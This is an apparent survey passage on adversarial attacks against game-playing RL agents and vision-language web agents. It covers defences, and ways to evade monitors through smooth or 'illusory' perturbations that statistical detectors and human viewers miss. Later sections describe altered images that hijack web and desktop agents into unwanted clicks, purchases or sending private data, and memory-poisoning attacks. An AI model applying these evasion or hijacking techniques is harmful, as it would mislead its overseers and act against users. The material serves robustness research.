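An attacker who makes the agent choose wrongly at every step may do less harm than one who sometimes lets it choose correctly. Qiaoben and colleagues show this with a small grid world in which the agent can reach a reward of +1 or a penalty of −1 only by moving right from a particular square. An attacker who always opposes the agent's choice makes this move less likely, which also makes the agent less likely to reach the penalty. A better attacker lets the agent move right and then steers it to the penalty.

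The attack therefore has two stages. The attacker first trains a "deceptive policy" that earns as little reward as possible in the same environment. During the attack, the attacker perturbs each observation so that the victim's action probabilities match those of the deceptive policy. The attacker needs access to the environment to train the deceptive policy, but not for long. The deceptive policies for Atari trained for one million steps, compared with ten million for the DQN victims.

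The table shows the average returns of DQN agents over five episodes. Within each game, all the attacks had the same L2 bound, and the last three used ten steps of PGD.

| Attack | Qbert | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,402 | 509 | 2,252 |
| Random noise | 7,380 | 217 | 976 |
| Away from the preferred action | 210 | 172 | 211 |
| Towards an action with a low estimated value | 158 | 96 | 150 |
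| Towards the deceptive policy | 14 | 0 | 7 |

The last three rows use the same perturbation size and search method, so their differences come from the attacker's goal. A more thorough search doesn't make up for a poor goal. In Space Invaders, when the attacker pushed the agent away from its preferred action with one gradient step instead of ten, the return fell to 79.5, less than half the return after the ten-step search. With only five episodes, some of this difference may be due to chance.

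The two-stage attack isn't always the strongest either. On a simulated running robot, it lowered the average return from 7,102 to −315, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning lowered the return to −658.

### A budget for the whole episode

Another way to account for time is to give the attacker one budget for all the frames together. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the L2 norm of the whole sequence of perturbations:

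√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) ≤ B

The attacker can spread the total budget B evenly across frames or concentrate it on the frames that matter. With B fixed, altering only a quarter of the frames allows twice the change per pixel in each. Under a per-frame bound, skipping a frame does not allow a larger change later.

Their defence, policy smoothing, adds random noise to each observation before the agent sees it. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the agent wins with probability p when it plays with this noise and without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget it still wins with a probability of at least

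Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 0.95 and B equals σ, the guarantee is Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 74%. If B is twice σ, it drops to 36%.

This is hard to prove because the attacker can adapt. The attack at step ten may depend on the random noise at step nine and on how the agent reacted to it, so standard proofs for classifiers don't apply. Kumar and colleagues show that the worst case across all possible games and policies is no worse than when the attacker uses the whole budget on a single value in the first observation. They also construct a game in which the guarantee is exact.

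A per-step proof must show that every action stays the same, so it gives no guarantee about the return if an attacker can alter even one action in an episode. Policy smoothing guarantees the return directly, so the agent can make a wrong move while the ball is far away without losing the guarantee.

However, the budgets it can cover are small compared with ordinary per-frame bounds. Suppose σ is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 grey levels, which is already heavy noise. A budget equal to σ allows every pixel in one 84 × 84 frame to change by 0.6 grey levels, or every pixel in 100 frames to change by 0.06. A bound of one grey level per frame allows about 16 times as much total change over 100 frames. Erasing a two-pixel Pong ball from a single frame would take an L2 norm of 0.83, which also exceeds the budget of 0.2.

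Kumar and colleagues tested a shortened version of Pong that ends after the first point, typically about 100 steps, and a shortened version of Freeway that ends after 250 steps. They estimated the guarantees from 10,000 episodes. In Pong, the guaranteed performance of the smoothed agent was better than the measured performance of an undefended agent under attack. For full games of Pong, they found that the guarantees "unfortunately do not scale" with length.

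They also attacked the smoothed agents, which did much better than the guarantees required. They couldn't tell whether the guarantees were too cautious or their attack was too weak.

### What robust training achieves

Simply training an agent on attacked frames often fails as a defence. Zhang and colleagues tested a DQN agent that had trained with attacks on half its frames. It won Pong by only 10.1 points without an attack and lost by 21 with one. A simulated walking robot trained in a similar way earned a reward of −11 without an attack, compared with 4,620 after ordinary training.

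For each frame the agent visits, their own method for DQN agents, SA-DQN, searches B(s) for the observation that most favours another action. It penalises the network unless the original action still leads by a small margin. The next table compares SA-DQN with RADIAL, Oikarinen and colleagues' method, which penalises overlapping score ranges. Both agents were trained with a bound of one grey level and attacked with ten-step PGD on every frame. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

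| Game and agent | No attack | 1 grey level | 3 grey levels | 5 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway, RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
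| RoadRunner, RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

At one grey level, an ordinary DQN agent scored 0 in Freeway and RoadRunner, 29.5 in BankHeist and −21 in Pong, so both defences are a large improvement against this attack. The two defended Pong agents were indistinguishable at one and three grey levels, but at five levels one won every point and the other lost almost every point.

The choice of ε can reverse the ranking of two agents. Oikarinen and colleagues tested simulated running robots, which don't use images. At ε = 0.075, an undefended robot earned a reward of 5,179, more than the 4,179 earned by one trained with Zhang and colleagues' method. At ε = 0.15, the undefended robot's reward dropped to 1,484, while the defended robot still earned 4,173.

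### When the attacker is weak

A high score under attack may also mean that the attack was poor. Zhang and colleagues attacked the walking robot using the value estimates it had learned during training, and its return hardly changed (4,589). When they trained a new value estimate for the attack, the return fell to 914 at the same bound.

Games show the same problem. Oikarinen and colleagues' undefended A3C agent still won Pong by 21 points under PGD with a bound of three grey levels. Kos and Song had done serious damage to an A3C Pong agent with a bound about 12 times smaller. The networks differed, and Oikarinen and colleagues think their agent's pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area, helped it resist small changes. They also suspect that A3C's more random training made it better at recovering from occasional wrong moves. But PGD was designed only to change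 the agent's actions, not to make it lose.

To make their evaluation depend less on a particular attack, Oikarinen and colleagues calculate a "greedy worst-case reward". At each step, they use interval bounds to list every action that a perturbation within ε might cause, then make the agent take the one it rates lowest. The undefended A3C agent had seemed perfect when each pixel could change by up to three grey levels, but in this test it lost Pong by 21 points with a limit of one grey level.

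This greedy measure is too pessimistic if the intervals are too wide. It can also be too optimistic, because choosing the lowest-rated action at each step may miss a worse sequence, as in the grid world. On a short Freeway task, Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy measure with a search through every sequence of actions that the intervals allow. The two agreed in most episodes, but the greedy measure was too optimistic in a few.

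In RoadRunner, the SA-DQN agent scored 44,300 under PGD at one grey level and 0 on the greedy measure. Its true worst case could be anywhere between these scores. The RADIAL agent scored 44,445 under PGD and 45,770 on the greedy measure, so it is robust at this bound by both tests.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the agent's action on a particular frame. In a game without randomness, if the first action of an episode is certified, the game moves to the same state as it would have without an attack. The same reasoning applies to each later frame, so an attacker can't change the return if every action in the episode is certified.

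A single uncertified action breaks this chain, because the agent may then reach states that nobody has checked. With perturbations of up to one grey level, 99.4% of the RADIAL agent's actions in RoadRunner were certified, which would leave about six uncertified in an episode of 1,000 decisions. The share alone isn't enough to tell whether those six matter. In Pong, the share was 100% for SA-DQN and 89.4% for RADIAL, although RADIAL did far better against larger perturbations.

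Certificates for past episodes also don't cover new frames, so Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common term "certified defense" for training methods like theirs. An agent could compute a new certificate for each frame it receives. The true frame is within ε of the received one, so if the certificate shows that no change of up to ε to the received frame alters the action, the attack hasn't altered it.

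A certified action can still be a bad one. An agent that ignores the screen and always presses the same button would have all its actions certified. In Freeway, the SA-DQN agent had 100% of its actions certified at a bound of one grey level, but it scored 30 without an attack, compared with 33.9 for an ordinary DQN agent. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that terms such as "robustness" can sound more convincing to non-experts than the methods justify, because the methods cover only changes within a norm bound.

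### Whether robustness has a price

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent can become robust without giving up normal performance. The paper assumes that the best action for the true state is also the best action for every observation the attacker may show. A policy that always takes the best action for what it sees then also takes the best action for the true state. The best policy without an attacker is therefore also the best policy with one, which removes the problem Zhang and colleagues found, that a best policy may not exist.

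The assumption excludes cases like the grey box, where a change of 16 levels makes a blocked path look clear. Li and colleagues argue that almost none of the possible states in complex tasks are like this. Such states could still be common in practice, since a robot in a warehouse full of grey boxes might meet one every minute. Their experiments with the fast gradient sign method and PGD support the assumption for those attacks, which are designed to change the agent's choice. SHIFT is designed to violate the assumption by removing pedestrians from the image.

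If the ordinary best policy is already robust, something else must explain why ordinary agents fail. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to DQN training, which reduces the average error of the Q estimates over the frames the agent sees. Suppose the estimates are exact for 999 out of 1,000 possible inputs and wrong by 1 for the last. The average error is only 0.001, but the largest error is 1, and an attacker will look for that input. Li and colleagues conclude that training should reduce the largest error instead.

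*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), the earlier conference version, introduced CAR-DQN, an agent that does this approximately because the true maximum is too hard to compute. The 2025 paper extends the method to PPO, an algorithm that trains action probabilities directly. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on Atari games and simulated robots, both with and without attacks.

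Experiments with earlier defences give mixed evidence on whether robust training lowers reward when there is no attack. A simulated humanoid trained with Zhang and colleagues' method earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack, compared with 5,271 and 884 after ordinary training. In Jumper, a ProcGen game, robust training by Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the score without an attack from 8.7 to 6.6 on the training levels. Under an attack with a bound of five grey levels, the robust agent scored 6.8 and the ordinary one 3.4. Li and colleagues' theory implies that a better training method could avoid the loss in Jumper, provided that no change within the bound makes one situation look like another that requires a different move.

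## Detecting an attack across a sequence of frames

Someone who monitors an agent can compare each frame with the ones before it, and a bound on each frame does little to limit what this comparison reveals. Let δₜ be the perturbation at time t. If no perturbation exceeds ε, two successive ones can still differ by twice as much:

‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖∞ ≤ ‖δₜ‖∞ + ‖δₜ₋₁‖∞ ≤ 2ε

The background in Pong is at grey level 87, so an attacker with ε = 8 can show a background pixel at 95 in one frame and 79 in the next, which cuts the light the pixel emits by about a third. If the attacker picks the sign of each pixel's change at random in every frame, about half the pixels jump by 16 levels between consecutive frames and the others stay the same. The fast gradient sign method and PGD normally compute a new perturbation for each input, so they don't prevent such jumps.

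### When people see flicker

People are most sensitive to flicker when a large, bright area brightens and dims about 10 times a second. Under good conditions, they can detect changes in brightness of about 1% at that rate. Above roughly 50 to 60 times a second, most people see a steady light. This limit is lower for fine patterns, because vision responds slowly to fine detail. These thresholds come from experiments with simple lights and patterns, so they are only a rough guide to whether people would notice flicker in attacked game screens.

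On a display that shows 60 frames a second, a pixel that alternates between 95 and 79 completes 30 cycles a second. In a fine pattern, the eye would mostly average the two values, and the average light is within about 1% of the clean pixel's. Fast flicker can therefore hide a perturbation better than a steady pattern. But an Atari agent usually chooses an action only every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. If the attacker keeps each perturbation on the screen for four frames, the bound ε is the same, but the pixel completes 7.5 cycles a second, close to the rate at which people notice flicker most easily.

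### Thickness and roughness

Attacks on video classifiers offer a way to measure changes over time. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes attacks on networks that recognise human actions such as juggling. The attacks add the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and vary the offset from frame to frame. Each frame is slightly brighter, darker or tinted but contains no added pattern, so someone checking saved frames one at a time might find nothing wrong.

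For a video of T frames, with an offset δₜ,c for each colour channel c, they define two averages:

thickness = (1/3T) Σₜ Σ_c |δₜ,c|

roughness = (1/3T) Σₜ Σ_c |δₜ,c − δₜ₋₁,c|

Thickness measures the average size of the offset added to each frame, and roughness measures the average change in the offset between consecutive frames, with the first frame compared with the last. If the offsets in all three channels are 4, 4, 4, 4, the thickness is 4 and the roughness is 0. If they are 4, −4, 4, −4, the thickness is unchanged but the roughness is 8. The L-infinity norm is 4 in both cases. Pony and colleagues penalise squared versions of thickness and roughness when they compute an attack. They also penalise δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁, where δₜ is the offset in frame t, which is large in magnitude when the offset spikes and falls back.

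Reducing an attack's thickness (its average offset) tends to increase its roughness (its average change between frames), and vice versa. On a juggling video that Pony and colleagues chose because it was hard to attack, the attack with the least thickness had a thickness of 7.6 grey levels and a roughness of 12.3. The attack with the least roughness had a thickness of 19.0 and a roughness of 5.6. They found the second attack less noticeable despite its greater thickness. This is their own judgement, which readers can check against the posted videos.

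Faint attacks, each computed for one video, fooled the main network on every one of hundreds of videos, with an average thickness of about 2.6 grey levels. A single sequence of offsets meant to work on any video had to be much stronger. With offsets of up to 51 levels, it fooled the network on 93% of videos, while random flicker within the same limit fooled it on 32% to 48%.

Pony and colleagues also produced the flicker in a real room with a coloured LED bulb. The general-purpose version was visible, but they point out that an observer might see the light flicker without suspecting an attack.

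### Fixed and slowly changing patterns

An attacker can avoid flicker by adding the same pattern to every frame, as in UAP-O. The perturbation then changes only when the attack starts, or never if the attack starts with the episode. However, a fixed pattern stays in place while the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a window, and viewers have the whole episode to notice it.

A program that has the correct pixel values can find a fixed pattern by averaging frames. If a background pixel in Pong should be 87 and the attacker adds 2 levels to it in every frame, its average over 100 frames is 89. If the attacker instead adds or subtracts 2 at random in each frame, the average typically differs from 87 by only 0.2.

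Between these extremes, an attacker can let the pattern change slowly. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) limits both the perturbation at each step and its difference from the previous one. For pixels, the two conditions would be

‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖∞ ≤ ρ

With ε = 8 and ρ = 1, a pixel needs 16 frames to go from 8 levels too bright to 8 levels too dark. The ordinary bound already permits every sequence that meets both conditions, so adding the second can't make the worst case worse. It can still help an attacker who cannot search every possibility, because it narrows the search. The paper reports that these attacks notably affect agents trained to be robust. In a later variant, *TCRL* (2026), the limit on change depends on the size of the previous perturbation and can grow during the episode, so it gives weaker protection against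 visible jumps.

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare fixed, slowly changing and frame-by-frame perturbations on DreamerV3, an image-based agent that acts on an internal summary of past frames. They argue that the summary dilutes perturbations that change from frame to frame.

The CIVA attack first collects 600 perturbations that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward, and extracts the 32 patterns that best account for them. During the attack, it adds a weighted mixture of these patterns to each frame. To keep the mixture from changing abruptly, it sets each new weight to 75% of the old weight plus 25% of the weight that would be best for the current frame.

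The table shows average results over five episodes with ε = 24/255. "Change" is the average absolute change in the perturbation from one frame to the next, apparently in grey levels. The fixed pattern uses the method of Tekgul and colleagues, while MAD and DAPGD compute a new perturbation for each frame. The walker is a simulated robot.

| Attack | Walker: return | Change | SSIM | Pong: return | Change | SSIM |
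|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | – | 1 | 21 | – | 1 |
| Fixed pattern | 731 | 0 | 0.656 | 18 | 0 | 0.344 |
| MAD | 935 | 9.1 | 0.748 | 7 | 4.4 | 0.864 |
| DAPGD | 773 | 12.3 | 0.501 | 19 | 17.2 | 0.719 |
| CIVA | 704 | 0.65 | 0.710 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.566 |

CIVA did the most damage in both tasks with very little change between frames. When Wang and colleagues removed the averaging of weights, the change between frames rose from 0.65 to 1.75, but the attack became only slightly more damaging, with the walker's return falling from 704 to 697. An attacker may therefore be able to avoid flicker without doing much less damage.

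A perturbation can be smooth over time without being faint. In Pong, MAD's perturbation changed about 11 times as much between frames as CIVA's, but MAD's frames were more like the originals. A perturbation with a low average change can also be visible. If a pattern shifts every pixel by 24 levels once a second and otherwise stays fixed, its average change at 60 frames a second is 0.4 levels, about the same as CIVA's in Pong, but a viewer would probably see a flash every second. A better report would include both the average and the largest change between frames, and a test with viewers.

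### Comparing the frame with a forecast

A program can also look for frames that don't follow from earlier ones. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, train a network to predict the current frame from the last few frames and the agent's actions. The policy then processes both the predicted frame x̂ₜ and the received frame xₜ. If the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold H, the program reports an attack:

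Σₐ |π(a | x̂ₜ) − π(a | xₜ)| > H

Suppose that, given the predicted frame, the policy would move a paddle up with probability 0.9, move it down with probability 0.05 and keep it still with probability 0.05. On the received frame, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05. The distance is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6, out of a possible 2. Comparing actions makes the test insensitive to harmless errors in the forecast, such as a slightly blurred score. After an alarm, the agent can keep playing by acting on the predicted frame.

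The team tested this method, called visual foresight, on DQN agents in five Atari games. They trained a prediction network for each game on a million frames, recorded while the agent took random actions 30% of the time. The attacker altered half the frames, using three attack methods with an L-infinity bound of 0.003, or about three-quarters of a grey level.

Lin, Liu and colleagues plotted the precision of detection (the share of alarms that are correct) against its recall (the share of attacks that cause an alarm). They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action. Visual foresight did better than three detectors that examine one frame at a time, and the distance between action probabilities still revealed the attack when it continued for 200 frames. In Pong, more accurate forecasts led to better detection.

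The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector. Lin, Liu and colleagues expected attacks on earlier frames to have little effect on the forecast, because the perturbations are meant to fool the policy, not the prediction network. Tekgul and colleagues later tested the defence against patterns reused from frame to frame. The table gives average returns over ten episodes at ε = 0.01. OSFW(U) is another reusable attack, computed from the average gradient over the first frames of a recorded episode.

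| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 | 34 | 32 |
| Fast gradient sign | −21 | 21 | 0 | 32.6 |
| UAP-S | −21 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| OSFW(U) | −21 | −21 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

Visual foresight restored the agent's score under the fast gradient sign method but only partly under the reusable patterns, and in Pong it didn't help at all against OSFW(U). A likely reason is that the frames the network forecasts from already contain the same pattern. The network may copy the pattern into the predicted frame, so the policy makes the same mistake on the predicted and actual frames. Reusing a pattern can thus reduce flicker and also weaken this kind of detector.

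An attacker who knows about the detector could choose perturbations that fool both the policy and the prediction network. Lin, Liu and colleagues leave this as an open problem. They argue that such an attacker would have to start several frames early, which gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. They also warn that the method needs accurate forecasts, which are possible in games and controlled settings but much harder for a robot outdoors.

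### Looking for unusual actions

Tekgul and colleagues propose AD³, a detector that monitors an agent's actions and ignores the images. It records how often each action follows each other action during normal play. During deployment, it compares these frequencies with those of the current episode and raises an alarm if they differ too much for too long. For Pong, the normal frequencies came from 12 episodes and the threshold from another 24.

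At ε = 0.01, AD³ detected all five types of attack in Pong without false alarms. It was a little less reliable in Freeway, where some attacks caused few changes in the agent's actions. Breakout was harder because attacked episodes often ended before AD³ had enough actions to analyze. With the Pong settings, it skips the first 400 decisions and then examines a window of 200, so the earliest alarm comes after about 40 seconds of play. That is soon enough to stop a long game but not to prevent a robot from hitting a pedestrian. An attacker can avoid detection by altering only a few important frames.

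The size of the perturbation matters for detection with AD³ only through its effect on the agent. A similar monitor might suit the web agent that runs overnight, since it could be used to detect an unusual series of clicks even if the logged screenshots looked normal.

### Attacks that keep the sequence plausible

If monitors look for implausible sequences, an attacker can try to produce plausible ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues express this as a limit on trajectories, the sequences of observations and actions that the agent experiences. Let P(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ without an attack and Q(τ) its probability under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different the two distributions are:

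KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ) / Q(τ)]

The attacker minimises the agent's expected return while keeping this divergence at or below a limit κ. (Franzmeyer and colleagues call the limit ε, but it is not a pixel bound.) If κ is 0, the attack is statistically undetectable.

In their one-step example, the agent normally sees state A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and an attacker who always shows the wrong state swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is then

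(1/3) log(1/2) + (2/3) log 2 ≈ 0.23

with natural logarithms. Divergences add up over independent episodes, so after 20 episodes the total is about 4.6, and the evidence for an attack is typically around 100 to 1. The undetectable attack, which leaves the two probabilities unchanged, has a divergence of 0. The reported returns of 1 without an attack, 0 under the detectable attack and 1/6 under the undetectable one are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and nothing for a wrong action. Under the undetectable attack, the agent acts correctly only in B, where the reward is small.

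The limit has to cover whole trajectories because a sequence can be impossible even if each frame is normal. An attacker who shuffled the frames of a Pong game would show every frame as often as before, but the ball would jump around the screen.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues use symmetry to construct a "perfect" attack. Suppose a pendulum is equally likely to start on the left or the right. The attacker shows the agent a pendulum on the opposite side, then simulates how it would move in response to the agent's actions. The agent sees motion that obeys the laws of physics but differs from the real pendulum's. The attack depends on uncertainty about the starting position. If the pendulum always started in the same place and moved without randomness, any false observation would be detectable in principle.

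They also train attackers by reinforcement learning to reduce the agent's return while keeping the false observations close to plausible motion. The training penalises the squared distance between each false observation and the one that should follow from the previous false observation and the agent's action.

### Automated detection

The tests used four simulated systems: a cart that balances a pole, a pendulum and two robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. The detector learned from normal episodes to score how unusual each step was. Another rule added up the evidence over an episode, with a threshold that gave a false-alarm rate of 3%. The table gives the agent's average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. The ordinary attack and the learned illusory attack were both trained by reinforcement learning, but the ordinary attack had no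 limit on divergence. Both had an L2 budget of 0.2 per step, on observations scaled by their largest absolute value. The perfect attack had a budget of 1.

| System | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Cart and pole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
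| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught ordinary attacks in nearly every episode at the larger budget, and between 76% and 100% of ordinary learned attacks at the smaller budget of 0.05. It flagged illusory attacks no more often, or barely more often, than normal play. Avoiding detection limits the harm an attacker can do, but how much varies widely by task. The reduction is negligible with the cart and pole, whereas the perfect illusory attack on Hopper left the agent with about 70% of its normal return.

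The low detection rates of the learned attacks depend partly on this detector, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the limit on divergence in each system to suit the detector's sensitivity. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes and none of the attacked ones, which suggests that the false sequences were more predictable than real ones. A monitor that also looked for too little variation might detect them.

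### The study with ten people

Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten university students an introductory video of each of two systems, the pendulum and the cart with its pole. The students, who weren't told about attacks, then watched 42 short clips and said whether each showed the same system as the introduction. The table shows how often they said the system was different. The minimum-norm attack, which perturbs each observation as little as possible, works only on the cart.

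| Clips | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Learned illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Ordinary learned attack | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| Minimum-norm attack | – | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The students noticed most of the ordinary attacks but flagged illusory clips about as often as normal ones. However, each kind of clip received at most 120 answers, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. The students flagged a third of the normal clips, which suggests they found the task hard. The cart clips were only ten frames long.

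The agents in these experiments received between one and 17 numbers per step, such as angles and speeds, rather than images. The videos were rendered from those numbers, so every frame was clean and the students could judge only the motion. The study therefore tested whether people notice implausible movement, not altered pixels. An L2 budget on a few angles and speeds also can't be converted into an L-infinity bound on the pixels of a screen.

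### From a few numbers to images

Extending illusory attacks to images is hard because the attacker must estimate how probable a sequence of images is. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that, for one standard family of estimators, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of values in an observation. If d is 17, halving the error takes about 38 times as many samples. For a 64 × 64 colour image, d is 12,288 and the factor has more than 900 digits. Learned models can do much better because real frames from one game are very similar, but the models' forecasts are not exact probabilities.

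Wang and colleagues' comparisons include an image version of the illusory attack, which penalises the distance from a predicted frame instead of the divergence between trajectories. At ε = 24/255 it lowered DreamerV3's return in Pong only from 21 to 16, and the perturbation changed by an average of 9.6 grey levels between frames. They measured the attack's smoothness and similarity but not how often a detector would catch it, so the result is weak evidence about what a true illusory attack on images could do. SHIFT is closer to the illusory attack's aim, but it doesn't limit the divergence either.

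## Web agents and robots driven by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. In a web agent, the input is a screenshot and the user's request, and the model writes a reply such as "click item 3", which other software turns into a mouse click. Some robots use a similar network, a vision-language-action model, which outputs the robot's movements. Researchers attack both with the gradient methods they developed for classifiers and game-playing agents, and many still limit the attack with an L-infinity bound. But an attacker on the web can seldom change the whole screenshot, and people who see the altered part have usually never seen the original.

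### Control over part of the screen

A seller on a shopping site can change only the pictures and text in their own listing. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested what such a seller could achieve. They wrote 200 tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. In each task, the attacker tries to make the agent do something the user did not ask for, such as add a particular item to the shopping cart. The attacker may change the pixels of one picture, which fills less than 5% of the page, by up to 16/256, or just under 16 grey levels. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

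The highest success rate was 67%. The agents that failed included some built on large commercial models such as GPT-4o. Every run started on the page with the altered picture, so these rates don't account for the chance that an agent never opens that page. Wu and colleagues justify the bound as a "common imperceptibility standard" and cite earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues.

Agents that operate a whole computer receive screenshots of more than web pages. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, study pictures that an attacker hides in a desktop wallpaper or a social media post. They limit the area and the pixel change separately. If R is the set of pixel values the attacker controls, the perturbation δ must satisfy

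δᵢ = 0 outside R, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε inside R

where every δᵢ is a whole number of grey levels, so rounding to 8 bits cannot erase it. The agent's software resizes the screenshot and draws numbered boxes around buttons and links, and the altered picture must leave those boxes as they were. Aichberger and colleagues report that such pictures can make an agent carry out harmful commands, such as sending the user's private data to the attacker. The pictures also worked with requests and screen layouts that played no part in preparing them.

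In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) assume a trustworthy website and an attacker who is an ordinary merchant or advertiser. The attacker controls one region, such as an advertising slot, of about 300 × 300 pixels, or about 10% of a 1280 × 720 screenshot. The attacker cannot use pop-ups or hidden text, or change the site's own buttons. The main test used 163 tasks with saved screenshots of real websites, and an attack succeeded if the agent named both the action and the page element that the attacker had chosen. Against four open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, the attack succeeded in 70% to 97% of tasks.

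### From an altered picture to a click

An altered picture has to affect several steps before it changes what the agent does in the browser. Some agents use a second network to write captions for the main model. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the caption supports the attacker's goal 80% of the time and the main model follows captions half the time. The attack can then succeed at most 40% of the time, unless the attacker also misleads a later step.

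Adding a component that checks the agent's work reduced the attack's success by a relative 23% when the attacker ignored the checker. When the attacker also targeted the added components, success was 15% to 20% higher than against an agent without them.

Han and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the browser clicks the attacker's item. They tested their method, WebMirage, with four agent set-ups and six open models on 2,250 tasks, covering 13 public websites and a copy of a shop. In every task, the agent had succeeded without an attack and had chosen an item other than the attacker's, so each successful attack changed the agent's decision. The researchers swapped in the altered pictures on their own computer, so none reached a real site.

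WebMirage succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average. Han and colleagues also adapted Wu and colleagues' method to the same tasks with the same bound of 16/255, and it succeeded in only 9% to 16%. Since the bound was the same, the gap comes from what each attack is designed to change. The older method changes how a model describes the picture, whereas WebMirage targets the few words of the reply that determine the click.

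On the shopping tasks, the attack's mean success rate over five models was 73.2% at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255. Halving the bound from 32 to 16 grey levels lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points, and halving it again lowered it by about 21. Since 8 was the smallest bound tested, these results don't show where the attack stops working.

The 91.9% figure comes from page layouts that the researchers had used to prepare the attack, although the user's requests were new. When the item moved or its neighbours changed, success fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points. Success was lowest on a home-services site, where the pictures are small and close together. The lowest rate there, for one combination of model and layout, was 60.9%.

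In full runs with SeeAct, one of the agents, 90.0% of attacks changed the agent's choice, and 86.9% also led it to buy, book or select the attacker's item. Login pages, pop-ups or loading errors stopped most of the runs that ended between those two steps.

### Attackers who don't have the model

Han et al. and Dai et al. both give the attacker a copy of the model to use in preparing the images. WebMirage images still worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 23.8% on models from other families. MIRAGE images worked 10.5% of the time on average when transferred to another model.

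Two of those other models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were commercial. On GPT-5.4, the MIRAGE pictures succeeded 8.4% of the time, while plain text in the same region that openly told the agent what to do succeeded 13.5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pictures succeeded 13.2% of the time and the best text 12.3%. An attacker who can't inspect the model may gain nothing by hiding the message in faint noise.

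Bouzidi and colleagues studied attacks on an assistant's long-term memory. The attacker has no access to the assistant's model or memory, and prepares the pictures using public image networks. The attacker may change any pixel in a picture by up to 16/255 before the assistant stores it. In one example, a dietary assistant misremembers a healthy meal as a high-calorie one.

They ran two kinds of test on five memory systems. In the first, earlier conversation described what the picture showed, and an attack counted as successful if the assistant's later answer resembled the attacker's target picture. This happened 61.6% of the time. Replacing the user's photo outright with the target picture raised the rate only to 67.9%. In the second, the picture introduced a new topic, and the later answer contained the attacker's false claim 58.4% of the time.

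These attacks probably transfer better than WebMirage, which has to produce one exact click, because they only have to change what a picture appears to show, and networks that describe pictures have a lot in common. However, the sample in the second test looks small. With GPT-4o, every memory system's success rate is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 questions per system, so one answer would move the rate by about six percentage points. The attacker also needs more access than a seller has, such as control of the server that hosts the picture or of software between the camera and the assistant.

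### Robots that follow instructions

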